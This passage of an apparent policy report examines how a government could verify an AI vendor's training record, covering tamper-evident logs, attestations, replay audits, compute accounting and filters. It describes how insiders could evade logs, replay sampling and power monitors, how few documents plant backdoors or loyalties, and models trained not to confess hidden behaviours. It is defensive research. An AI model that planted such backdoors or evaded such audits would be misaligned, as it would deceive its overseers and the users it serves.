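Consider a vendor that trains on 100 trillion tokens, about 17 times as many as in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. At 1,000 tokens per document, it has 100 billion documents to hash:

100 billion × 32 bytes = 3.2 terabytes

Keeping the upper levels of the tree as well would roughly double this, but the vendor can recompute them when needed. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below, and 2 multiplied by itself 37 times is about 137 billion, so there are at most 37 steps from a document to the root. An inclusion proof for the sanctions article therefore needs about 37 hashes, or 1,184 bytes, which would fit on one printed page.

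The vendor should build a separate tree for the dataset and log only its root, as a single entry, because logging the documents one at a time would be slow. Crosby and Wallach's program handled 1,750 signed events a second on one processor core in 2009, and at that rate 100 billion documents would take almost two years.

The text is much bigger than its hashes. At about four bytes per token, 100 trillion tokens take up 400 terabytes. A set of checkpoints can take up even more. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters fill 2 terabytes. A checkpoint from which training can resume also includes running averages for every weight, which with common settings bring the total to about 14 terabytes, so a hundred of these checkpoints take up 1.4 petabytes.

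Assuming a cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month, the vendor would pay $64 a month for the hashes, $8,000 for the text and $28,000 for the hundred checkpoints. The total is less than half a million dollars a year, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the vendor has no good financial reason to delete its training text. Keeping a full checkpoint after each of 100,000 updates would cost $28 million a month, and a vendor can reasonably refuse to do that.

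The vendor needs to keep the original documents as well as the hashes, because nobody can turn a hash back into a document. Valsorda points out that if an operator loses the original behind a logged hash, outsiders cannot distinguish this from a refusal to hand over something incriminating. A contract should therefore treat a missing original as a breach, whatever the vendor's explanation.

### Giving the entries a standard form

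A log can hold any text, so vendors also need to agree on what an entry contains. An entry can be an attestation, which is a signed statement that a named process took given inputs and produced given outputs. in-toto, an open framework for software supply chains, provides a widely used format. The "subject" of an in-toto attestation identifies the output files by their hashes, the "predicate type" identifies the kind of claim, and the "predicate" holds the details, such as the inputs and the program. The framework also lets a buyer specify the order of the steps and who may perform each one, then check the attestations against those rules.

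Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) builds on this for software by setting out increasingly strict protections for the systems that build programs and a standard way to describe each build. Chaudhuri and colleagues contrast these signed build records with an inventory, which lists what is in a product but not how it was made. By that distinction, Bynum's amendment asked for an inventory with some build history added.

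A third project, OpenSSF Model Signing, is narrower. The developer signs the finished model files so that a user can check that they have not changed since, but the signature covers nothing that happened during training. The model-sharing site Hugging Face lets developers sign their uploads, but few do. Chaudhuri and colleagues think this is probably because of the effort of managing the keys.

Vendors will probably keep good attestations only if software writes them automatically. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a small training service that does this. A customer uploads data, a starting model and settings. The service trains the model, hashes all the files and signs the attestation itself, so the customer has no chance to edit it. Hashing and signing took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

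The service achieves this by forbidding customers to run their own code. Researchers at a frontier company rewrite their training code all the time and could not work under that rule. The prototype handled only simple classification and regression tasks, which are far less complex than training a language model.

### Intel's Atlas and the cost of closer watching

Intel's *Atlas* framework (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) allows more freedom by running the training code inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that shields the code from whoever operates the machine and can report which code is running. A companion program hashes every file that enters or leaves a stage. When the stage ends, the program signs an attestation with a key generated inside the protected environment.

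Each attestation also includes the hashes of the attestations for its inputs. An auditor can follow these hashes from the finished model back to the first dataset. Atlas stores the attestations in a modified version of Rekor, an open-source log that uses a Merkle tree.

In preliminary tests by Spoczynski and colleagues, Atlas added less than 8% to the time needed to fine-tune small models, including BERT, a language model from 2018. The result is encouraging for fine-tuning but provides little evidence about pretraining on thousands of chips. The prototype protects data on its way to the graphics chips but does not fully cover what happens on them, where most of the computation for a large model takes place. It also does not address physical attacks on the hardware, which a vendor that owns its data centre is well placed to attempt.

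Logging every training step takes more time and memory than logging every stage. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) recorded each training step in a signed chain, for models with up to 2 billion parameters, so that an auditor could check the record by re-running a few steps. Training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. If the same slowdown applied to the larger Olmo 3 model, it would add about nine days to base training that took about 47. A frontier company competing with rivals would object much more to that delay than to the cost of storage.

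### Four stages and what each attestation binds

An attestation "binds" a file when it includes the file's hash, so an auditor can tell if someone later substitutes another file. The table shows the ministry's model at four stages.

| Stage | Inputs bound | Process bound | Output bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection and filtering | Root of the saved crawl, including the sanctions article as copied on 3 March 2025 | Code and settings of the filters; weights of the quality classifier | Root of the filtered corpus |
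| Pretraining | Root of the filtered corpus; hash of the starting weights | Training code, settings and the order of the data | Hash of the pretrained weights |
| Fine-tuning | Hash of the pretrained weights; root of the 37,000 pairs | Training code and settings | Hash of the fine-tuned weights |
| Reinforcement learning | Hash of the fine-tuned weights; roots of the prompts and environments | Judge's weights and instructions; training code and settings | Hash of the final weights; root of the attempts and scores |

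Each stage's output should be the next stage's input, so the two should have the same hash. If the hash recorded after fine-tuning differs from the one recorded before reinforcement learning, the weights changed in between. Comparing the hashes takes seconds and would reveal if an intruder had replaced a stored checkpoint with a poisoned copy.

The attestations are much stronger evidence of what the 37,000 pairs contain than of whether their description is accurate. Somebody typed the supplier's name and the claim that its staff wrote the questions into the record, and the attestations don't show that either is true.

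### Attempts to cheat the log

Suppose an employee slants the judge's instructions in May, which creates entry 6, and wants to hide this in September.

If the employee deleted the entry and rebuilt the tree, the witnesses would refuse to sign the new root, because no valid consistency proof would connect it to the roots they hold from the summer. Deletion would work only before a root containing the entry reached the witnesses, so the vendor should send them roots often. The employee could still destroy the file of instructions itself. The log would then prove that a file with a certain hash had existed, but nobody could recover the file from it.

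The employee could also backdate an entry, for instance by adding one in September that claims a safety team approved the new instructions in May. Nothing prevents the false date, but the August root does not cover the entry, so an auditor can tell that it was added later. Witnesses' signatures usually include a time, which helps to narrow down when. But a late entry may be innocent. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), a standard for logs of this kind, warns that entries may not appear in the order in which people signed them. The vendor therefore needs a deadline for adding entries, such as one hour after the event, so that auditors know when lateness is suspicious.

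With help from whoever operates the log, the employee might keep two versions, showing the ministry one without entry 6 and the company's auditors the real one. Laurie and colleagues concede that Certificate Transparency's own auditing does not prevent this. Witnesses do, if the log needs enough of their signatures. Any two sets of signatures must have a certain number of witnesses in common:

witnesses in common ≥ 2 × signatures required − total witnesses

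If two of three witnesses must sign, at least one would have to sign both versions, which an honest witness would not do. Requiring four of five raises the minimum overlap to three, so the trick would fail even if two witnesses were corrupt. If only three of ten must sign, the operator could use entirely different witnesses for each version. In that case, Valsorda suggests showing auditors signatures from at least eight of the ten, which restores the overlap.

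A stolen signing key is more dangerous, because a thief could use it to put a valid signature on a false attestation in the vendor's name. The thief could not change old entries, since the witnesses still have the old roots. The thief would have to put new forgeries in the log, where the vendor could notice them, only if the ministry rejects any attestation that lacks proof of inclusion. Birkholz and colleagues recommend much the same check to buyers. Keeping the key in a dedicated hardware device and replacing the key regularly would make theft harder, but neither measure helps against a chief executive who controls the key legitimately.

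A powerful enough quantum computer may one day let an attacker break the most commonly used signature schemes and forge signatures without stealing the signing key. A new log should therefore use a newer scheme designed to resist such computers. The log should also be able to switch schemes later, as Certificate Transparency can, because a government may rely on the records for many years. Roots that witnesses already hold would keep much of their value even if the old signatures became forgeable, provided the hash function remained secure.

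### False entries and missing ones

The log offers little protection if somebody lies at the start. If the Virginia supplier says its staff wrote all the answers and the vendor records this in good faith, the log will preserve the false statement. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly formatted but poisoned dataset would pass through their system unnoticed. The log does prevent the supplier or vendor from changing its account later, which could matter in court.

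An action that nobody logs is the most serious problem. If an employee adds 200 slanted examples to the fine-tuning run and leaves them off the list of inputs, the attestation will still contain a correct hash of the resulting weights. Those weights will enter the next stage with the expected hash, and every proof will be valid. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which describes a log of the documents and weights at each step, notes that checking such a log does not prove that the training happened as recorded.

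An AI agent that can run commands on the training computers might also add data or change a grader's settings without making a log entry. A vendor should run its logging program on separate machines, where neither agents nor training staff can switch it off or edit what it sends. The vendor can also set up the training computers to reject any file whose hash is not already in the log. That would stop most employees from adding the 200 examples without a record, but an administrator with enough access could disable the check.

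## Checking that nothing was left out of the log

Suppose the administrator does disable the check and trains the model on the 200 slanted examples without logging them. The log will be intact but incomplete, because it won't record everything that influenced the model.

Repeating the training gives the best evidence that the log is complete. If an auditor starts from a saved checkpoint, trains on the logged data and arrives at the next saved checkpoint, the logged data was enough to produce it. Doing this for the whole run, from harmless starting weights to the finished model, would rule out unlogged data. But repeating a whole run costs at least as much as the original. For large models, auditors can usually afford to repeat only a sample of the run, and random samples often miss small insertions.

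### How a replay audit works

A replay audit re-runs part of a training run from a checkpoint and the logged data to check whether this produces the next checkpoint. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes one for a client who pays an untrusted company to fine-tune a model.

Besides the weights and their running averages, the checkpoint has to contain the current learning rate, the state of the random-number generator and the program's place in the dataset. Without these, a re-run could produce different weights even if the vendor recorded the training honestly. The auditor also needs the training code, the settings and the examples in the order the vendor used them.

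Suppose the fine-tuning run on the 37,000 foreign-policy pairs uses 37 pairs per update, so one pass takes 1,000 updates, and the vendor saves a checkpoint every ten updates. When training ends, the vendor sends the log's final root to the witnesses. The auditor then uses random numbers that nobody could have known earlier to pick an interval, say updates 411 to 420. The auditor loads the checkpoint saved after update 410, checks its hash, trains on the 370 logged pairs, and compares the result with the checkpoint saved after update 420. If the administrator slipped slanted pairs into those ten updates, the two will differ.

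The auditor has to draw the intervals to check after the vendor has committed to its log. A vendor that knew them in advance could train honestly in those intervals and cheat in the others.

Xia and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained for 100 updates. They falsified two entries in the record, skipped one update, then drew ten updates at random to check. The eighth check exposed a false entry. By then the auditor's program had re-run 34 updates, because it had to start each check from an earlier checkpoint. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

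A replay will match if the harmful pairs are in the log, since the auditor will train on them too. It will also match if somebody hid the pairs inside the training code and the auditor runs that code without reading it.

### Honest re-runs can disagree

Computers round almost every result, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it goes left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different chips add long sums in different orders, so the same training on the same data can produce slightly different weights.

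The usual answer is to allow a tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the error in a replay like this:

error = distance between the two end points ÷ average distance the two runs moved

If the logged run and the re-run each moved the weights by 10 units and finished 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. The auditor can repeat honest training a few times to see how large the error normally gets, then reject anything clearly above that. An attacker's change will still pass if its effect is no larger than the rounding differences.

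Xia and colleagues demand an exact match instead. They re-ran 2,100 updates on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every one matched to the last bit. This required the same type of chip, the same software, and settings that fix the order of the chip's arithmetic. For the 7-billion-parameter models, training took 13% to 50% longer, with the largest slowdown on long texts. Nearly all of the slowdown came from fixing the order, and hashing and logging added less than 1%.

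In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, using their own versions of the basic operations, which give identical results on NVIDIA chips, ordinary processors and Apple computers. They released a hash of every update and a checkpoint for every hundred updates, so that anybody can re-run an update at home. Since few people could afford to check the whole run, they propose that many volunteers each check a small part of it.

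Their training cost about five times as much as it would have with standard software. A vendor spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run would not agree to that. Matching on one type of chip is a more reasonable demand, though the government would then need access to that type of chip.

### How small an addition can escape

Researchers first proposed replay as a way to settle who had trained a model. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a model's owner saves checkpoints as proof of having trained it. Others soon found ways to forge these records, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presents forgeries that take little computation and pass the checks under many settings.

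Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard: a vendor should be unable to fake its training data even if it spends more on the forgery than it did on the training. One of their defences calculates the model's random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single character in the dataset would change both, so a vendor could not easily work backwards from a finished model to an innocent-looking history. It would also be difficult to start from already-poisoned weights.

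The researchers tested their methods on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published checkpoints from models with up to a billion parameters. One test relies on a model being briefly better at predicting text it has just seen. An auditor who checks 1% of the data this way can catch a vendor that invented checkpoints, joined two separate runs together or skipped data it claimed to have used. Together, the new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the training. They do not reveal data that was added without being logged, because the auditor doesn't know what text to test for.

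Replaying the training revealed data that had been left out of the log. The researchers secretly added computer code to one stretch of training about 490 million tokens long, increasing its text by 5%. The re-run ended much further from the logged checkpoint than re-runs of honestly logged training did. The weights had also moved unusually far during that stretch, so an auditor would know where to look.

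That addition was about 25 million tokens, far more than an attacker may need. At 1,000 tokens each, the 250 documents in Anthropic's poisoning experiment would total 250,000 tokens, a hundredth as many. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not catch small additions or inserted backdoors. An attacker could also leave out some of the declared text to make room for the secret text, so that the weights change by a normal amount.

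Exact matching would remove much of this difficulty, since even one extra example would almost certainly change some of the weights, but the auditor would still have to replay the right interval.

### The odds of checking the right interval

Suppose a run has n intervals, somebody has altered m of them, and the auditor replays k at random. The chance of replaying at least one altered interval is:

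chance = 1 − C(n − m, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that miss every altered interval. The table gives the results for a run of 1,000 intervals, assuming that replaying an altered interval always exposes it.

| Intervals replayed | 1 altered | 5 altered | 20 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.4% |
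| 50 | 5.0% | 22.7% | 64.5% |
| 200 | 20.0% | 67.3% | 98.9% |

The auditor would have to replay 900 of the 1,000 intervals to have a 90% chance of catching a single altered one. If twenty were altered, replaying 108 would give the same chance of catching at least one.

Only the interval in which somebody added the poisoned data will fail when replayed. The poison's effect stays in the weights, but each later interval starts from the altered checkpoint and follows correctly from it, so it replays without error.

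Sampling is less likely to catch an attacker who needs little data. An attacker trying to change a model's answers on every topic might have to add text throughout training, which a modest sample would probably expose, but one planting a backdoor with 250 documents could try to fit them all into one interval. If a longer run doubles the number of intervals and the auditor's budget stays the same, the chance of finding that interval halves.

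Increasing the sample is expensive. Replaying 50 of 1,000 intervals takes about 5% of the original computing time, or up to 58,000 chip-hours for the base training of the larger Olmo 3 model. The vendor also has to keep the checkpoints. At the storage price used in the previous section, storing a thousand full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would cost about $280,000 a month.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by drawing the intervals during training and deleting the checkpoints they did not need, but their models had no more than 500,000 parameters. An auditor using this method should not reveal how many checks remain, or the vendor could wait until they run out.

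### Cheaper checks on every update

Running a weak test on every interval can catch alterations more reliably than running a perfect test on a few. Suppose one of 1,000 intervals was altered, and a test that takes little compute flags 60% of altered intervals and 1% of unaltered ones. The auditor could replay every flagged interval, which would mean about 11 replays, including about ten false alarms. This would give a 60% chance of catching the altered interval, compared with 5% for replaying 50 intervals at random.

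*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of this kind, called Proof-of-Training-Steps. After each update, the auditor repeats it on the declared data from the same starting weights, but only for the model's last layer or last few layers. If the result differs from the trainer's weights by more than the variation expected from honest training, the trainer probably used different data.

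The researchers tested the check on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using backdoors that made the models refuse normal requests or answer dangerous ones. Checking only the last layer took as little as a third as long as a training step, and it detected a difference in three of the models when 10% of a batch was poisoned. The fourth, Llama 3.2-1B, needed 50%, but checking a few more layers made the test sensitive enough to detect lower levels. The researchers also had the trainer secretly run up to three extra poisoned updates before reporting one. This was easier to detect because the weights had changed much more.

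An attacker could stay below the levels the researchers tested. Spreading 200 slanted examples evenly over the 1,000 updates would put one in every fifth batch, where it would make up less than 3% of the examples. The method also requires identical hardware and works poorly with LoRA, and they have not tried it on pretraining or reinforcement learning. Even at a third of the cost of training, checking every update of a frontier pretraining run would be too expensive.

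Liu and Sharma use a fingerprint that takes much less computation. Before and after each update, their program multiplies the weights by a fixed set of numbers to produce a small summary. The summary at the end of one update has to match the summary at the start of the next, so an attacker can't easily slip an extra update between two logged ones. The attacker has to falsify a logged update instead, and the program re-runs a random 1% of the logged updates. In tests, this almost always caught undeclared text in the amounts that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning.

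However, these experiments spread the undeclared text evenly through training, so they do not show whether 250 documents squeezed into a single update would still create a backdoor. If random replay were the only check, an attacker who falsified one update would have a 99% chance of escaping, and would have to falsify about 230 before the chance of detection reached 90%. Liu and Sharma also assume that the trainer cannot reverse-engineer the disguised program that signs the record, which runs on the trainer's own machines. A frontier AI company might be able to do so.

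An auditor can also use signals that training already produces to choose which updates to check. Xia and colleagues ranked updates by sudden changes in the model's error and in the size of the update, and drew most of their sample from the top 15%. When the cheating consisted of raising the learning rate in five of 200 updates, the auditor needed 19 checks for a 90% chance of picking one of them, compared with 74 under random sampling. When it consisted of skipping updates, the ranking was often worse than random sampling, and the auditor needed as many as 92 checks. The vendor also reports these signals and could smooth them. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, no statistical detector caught invented runs that reused statistics from genuine training, and only re-running the training exposed them.

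### Replaying all of the fine-tuning

Sampling is unnecessary when training is short. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. If the 37,000 pairs average 500 tokens and the vendor trains on them twice, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 7 quintillion operations. Donaghy and colleagues measured a speed of about 400 trillion operations a second for standard software. At that speed, one chip would take roughly five hours. A model thirty times larger would need about 150 chip-hours, which a government could easily afford.

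A government should therefore ask for a complete, exact replay of any fine-tuning done for it, starting from the hash of the pretrained weights. The administrator's 200 extra examples would then cause a mismatch wherever they were. Choi and colleagues object that full replay would require a government to have as much computing power as all AI developers combined. This objection is strong for pretraining but weak for fine-tuning that takes an afternoon.

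This would force an insider to act earlier, so the planted behaviour would have to survive everything the vendor later did to the model. It would not remove the threat from pretraining, where an attacker could still rely on chance.

### Reinforcement learning

The 2026 replay tests described above covered pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Choi and colleagues' defence against forged histories does not work for reinforcement learning, because it requires the dataset to be fixed before training starts.

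With good records, an auditor could still check a lot. For the update in which a model wrote eight briefings on sanctions, the auditor could rescore the saved briefings using the logged judge and its logged instructions, and see whether the scores match. The auditor could then recalculate the advantages and repeat the update to see whether it produces the logged weights. These checks would expose a score that somebody changed by hand.

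It would not prove that the model wrote the briefings. An employee could have replaced one with their own slanted version and let the judge score it as usual. To catch this, the auditor would need to make the starting model write the briefings again from the saved random seed, or at least calculate how likely the model was to write each one. That adds considerable computing time, because generating the attempts is often the slowest part of reinforcement learning.

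It is not enough for an auditor to repeat the logged actions in the environment either. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) points out that getting the same results shows that the log is consistent with the environment, but the training may still not have happened as claimed.

An auditor without the logs can try to detect the data by testing the model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning to test whether the developer used particular prompts. Prompts that the model already handled well leave only a weak trace, since it had little to learn from them. The auditor also needs a specific prompt to test, so the method can confirm a suspicion but cannot show that the log is complete.

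### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could avoid both the sampling problem and the need to show the auditor any data. It is a cryptographic proof that a vendor performed a calculation correctly, without revealing the calculation's private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training update from proofs that certify only some property of the training.

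Proofs of every update would be as good as replaying the whole run, but they are slow to produce. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs could work for frontier models, but for now replay is more practical.

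Proofs that need less computation establish less about the data. For example, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a vendor prove that a particular set of weights achieves a claimed score on chosen texts, but a model with a backdoor could achieve the same score.

### Looking for unlogged computing time

Training uses chips, so a government could also ask what the vendor's chips were used for outside the logged work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. The data centre's operator tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

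Monitoring power use to find unlogged training works best for large runs. When thousands of chips train a model together, their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The best disguise they tried could hide training in most five-minute observations, but they still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way over a full day.

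A brief fine-tune takes far less computation. Training the same 32-billion-parameter model on 200 examples of 500 tokens, with three passes through the data, takes less than two and a half minutes on one chip. The base training of the larger Olmo 3 model took up to 1.16 million chip-hours, about 29 million times as much. A vendor's engineers run many small experiments and restart failed jobs every day, so a few unexplained minutes would not stand out.

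Power meters are nowhere near precise enough to close this gap. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, estimates how much work an operator trying to evade detection could hide from a meter. In the worst case, the hidden work could exceed everything the machine could do in its declared number format, because the operator can switch to a faster format that uses less energy per operation. Under the tightest restrictions the paper considers, the hidden work could still reach 5.9% of capacity, or about 1,450 chip-hours a day for a cluster of 1,024 chips.

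Monitors can also fail without anybody noticing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines one that learns from reference measurements what permitted work looks like. When 7% of those measurements came from training, the monitor missed a full fine-tuning run every time and gave no sign of failure. A vendor could cause this by running a little training while the government was calibrating its equipment.

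The fine-tuning could also take place somewhere else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using inspections, suppliers' records and satellite images to search for undeclared clusters. None of these methods would detect an employee who copied the weights to eight chips rented for an hour.

Compute accounting therefore helps against a vendor that secretly trains a whole second model, but it offers little protection against the 200 examples. Hashes are more useful than power meters for those. Wherever the employee altered the weights, the altered copy has to get back into the pipeline, and its hash will not match that of the last logged checkpoint. The employee then has to falsify an interval to explain the difference, and replaying that interval would expose the falsification.

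The vendor must also show that the deployed model is the logged one, since the vendor could pass every audit and then serve different weights. It could let the government compare hashes where the model runs, or use a system like the one in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which records network traffic and re-runs random samples to check that only approved models are in use.

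## Whether a small poisoned insertion would be noticed in the records

Even with a complete and unaltered log, a reader would probably not notice 250 poisoned pages in a web-scale corpus. Poison in a fine-tuning dataset is much more likely to be noticed, because people and AI models can check every example, but disguising it makes detection less likely. The data is still useful because investigators can search it once they suspect something, and it can help auditors of the finished model decide what to test.

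### The 250-document experiment

The figure of 250 comes from a study by Anthropic with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They trained each configuration three times and added configurations that gave the two smaller models half or double the usual text, for a total of 72 models.

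Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for random text.

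The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 for every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but they worked about equally well on both.

This was a simple triggered behaviour, not a loyalty, since the models learned only one response to one phrase.

The team got similar results with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In that test, the attack needed more poisoned documents overall when each update contained a lot of poison, perhaps because the model has to learn the behaviour over several updates. This makes it harder for an attacker to confine the poison to a single update that a replay audit would probably miss. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Raising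 the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, so a vendor cannot count on a large dataset to dilute the poison.

Anyone who opened one of these pretraining documents would see that something was wrong. An ordinary quality filter might also remove a page that is half gibberish, but the researchers put the documents straight into the training data and did not test whether a filter would catch them. Text designed to make a model favour a foreign state would more likely be normal, well-written prose.

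### Whether the poison survives later training

Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, but two 2026 studies tested this for different kinds of poison.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers planted triggers in the pretraining data of models that were later trained to write computer commands. In models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the backdoor from the more effective of two poison designs survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious output in at most 0.06% of samples, so ordinary testing would rarely reveal the backdoor. But poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, which would be 100 billion tokens in a corpus of 100 trillion. The result therefore does not show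 that a backdoor from 250 documents would last.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines a general slant that needs no trigger. The researchers poisoned the training data with public online discussion that favoured one of two named entities. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, their smallest model preferred that entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap shrank from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4. Larger models, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15% of the original effect.

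The trigger may explain the difference. Clean fine-tuning data contains many ordinary questions that can correct a general slant, but it is unlikely to contain an attacker's secret phrase. If so, the poison that best survives later training is also the hardest to detect with ordinary tests.

### How much data a loyalty needs

Lamerton and Roger used 60,237 conversations, far more than 250, to train models with a narrow loyalty to a politician. The models encouraged extreme acts that would help the politician, but only when talking to users who already held extreme views. In many of the training conversations, the model refused because the user did not hold such views or because the act would have helped a different politician. These refusals taught the model when not to encourage such acts, and a reviewer would have seen nothing wrong with them.

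The trained models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the test conversations where it was supposed to appear, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where it was not. The researchers used the same method to train a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase, which worked every time after about 900 examples. The loyalty took nearly 70 times as much data.

Cruder loyalties may need much less data. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave models 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. One of their methods used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They then trained the models not to confess. The 3,000 demonstrations would make up about one-twelfth of a dataset the size of the ministry's 37,000 foreign-policy pairs.

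The 200 slanted answers in the earlier example are probably too few to teach a model a selective loyalty. They could still cause harm, since Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative. For now, the insertions that are easiest to hide produce the simplest behaviours. That could change if more capable models can learn a complicated loyalty from fewer examples.

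### A filter that catches 99.9%

A vendor's first defence is a content filter, a program or AI model that scores each document and removes suspicious ones. Banerjee and Aarne use a simple calculation to show how accurate such a filter would have to be. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or 287,500 tokens in total, are enough to create a backdoor. If the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker needs to plant a thousand times as many:

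250 ÷ 0.001 = 250,000 documents, or 287.5 million tokens

In a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, the attacker's 250,000 documents, which total about 290 million tokens, would be about 0.00029% of the text. If the filter catches only 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker needs 25,000. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents were somewhat longer, averaging 1,680 tokens. At that length, the 250,000 documents would total 420 million tokens.

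A language model could write 250,000 varied pages cheaply. It would be harder to get crawlers to collect them and to get them past deduplication and quality filters, but a state could do it.

The calculation assumes that the filter misses poisoned documents at random. An attacker who can test documents against the filter would plant only the ones that pass, and might again need just 250. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne want vendors to keep their filters secret and divide the work among separate teams, so that no insider knows the whole system. They also suggest inserting known malicious samples from time to time. If the filter stops catching them, somebody may have tampered with it.

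The calculation is too pessimistic if the attacker is less careful. A filter that let 250 poisoned documents through would also have caught 249,750 others. If the rejected documents shared an odd phrase or repeatedly praised the same government, someone reviewing them could notice the pattern and search the accepted documents for it. The vendor should therefore keep a record of what its filters removed as well as what it trained on.

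### The 100 million false alarms

Filters also flag harmless documents. If a filter wrongly flags only 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion documents, the result is:

100 billion × 0.001 = 100 million harmless documents to review

One person would need more than 800 working years to review the flagged documents at one minute each. If the corpus contained only 250 poisoned documents and the filter caught nearly all of them, about one in 400,000 flagged documents would be poisoned.

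The vendor could delete all the flagged documents without reading them. Banerjee and Aarne warn that realistic filters remove enough good text to make the model less capable, but losing 0.1% of the corpus seems minor. The loss would matter more if the false alarms were concentrated in one subject. For example, a filter that looks for foreign propaganda might remove much of the best writing on sanctions. Deleting the documents unread would also leave the vendor unaware of any attack.

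A better option is to have a more capable AI model read the flagged documents. At 1,000 tokens each, they contain 100 billion tokens. Assuming a price of $1 per million tokens, reading them would cost $100,000, compared with $100 million for the whole corpus. If the second model also flagged 0.1% of harmless documents, people would have 100,000 left to read, about ten months of work for one reviewer. In practice more would remain, because different models often wrongly flag the same harmless pages. The second model could also wrongly clear some of the poisoned pages.

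False alarms are much less of a problem in fine-tuning. A filter with the same error rate would wrongly flag 37 of the 37,000 foreign-policy pairs, and a reviewer could read those 37 in under an hour. A government has little reason to accept fine-tuning data that nobody has checked in full.

### How well a filter worked on a planted loyalty

Lamerton and Roger tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as a filter on their own poisoned data. They mixed the poison with ordinary chats in different proportions, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and asked the model to rate how concerning each one was on a scale from 1 to 5.

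| Share of training data that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The researchers rightly point out that even one flagged conversation can start an investigation. But the numbers are very small, and some of the poisoned conversations openly encouraged political violence. Subtle favouritism in a policy briefing would be much harder to recognise. The test also doesn't show how much of the poison the model missed.

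Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare poisoned pairs. If 200 of the 37,000 pairs are slanted, a random sample of 100 has a 58% chance of containing none of them. The vendor should have the model rate every pair. Even then, a slanted answer could be well argued and factually correct, and only a comparison with many other answers would show the favouritism.

### Searching for a suspected behaviour

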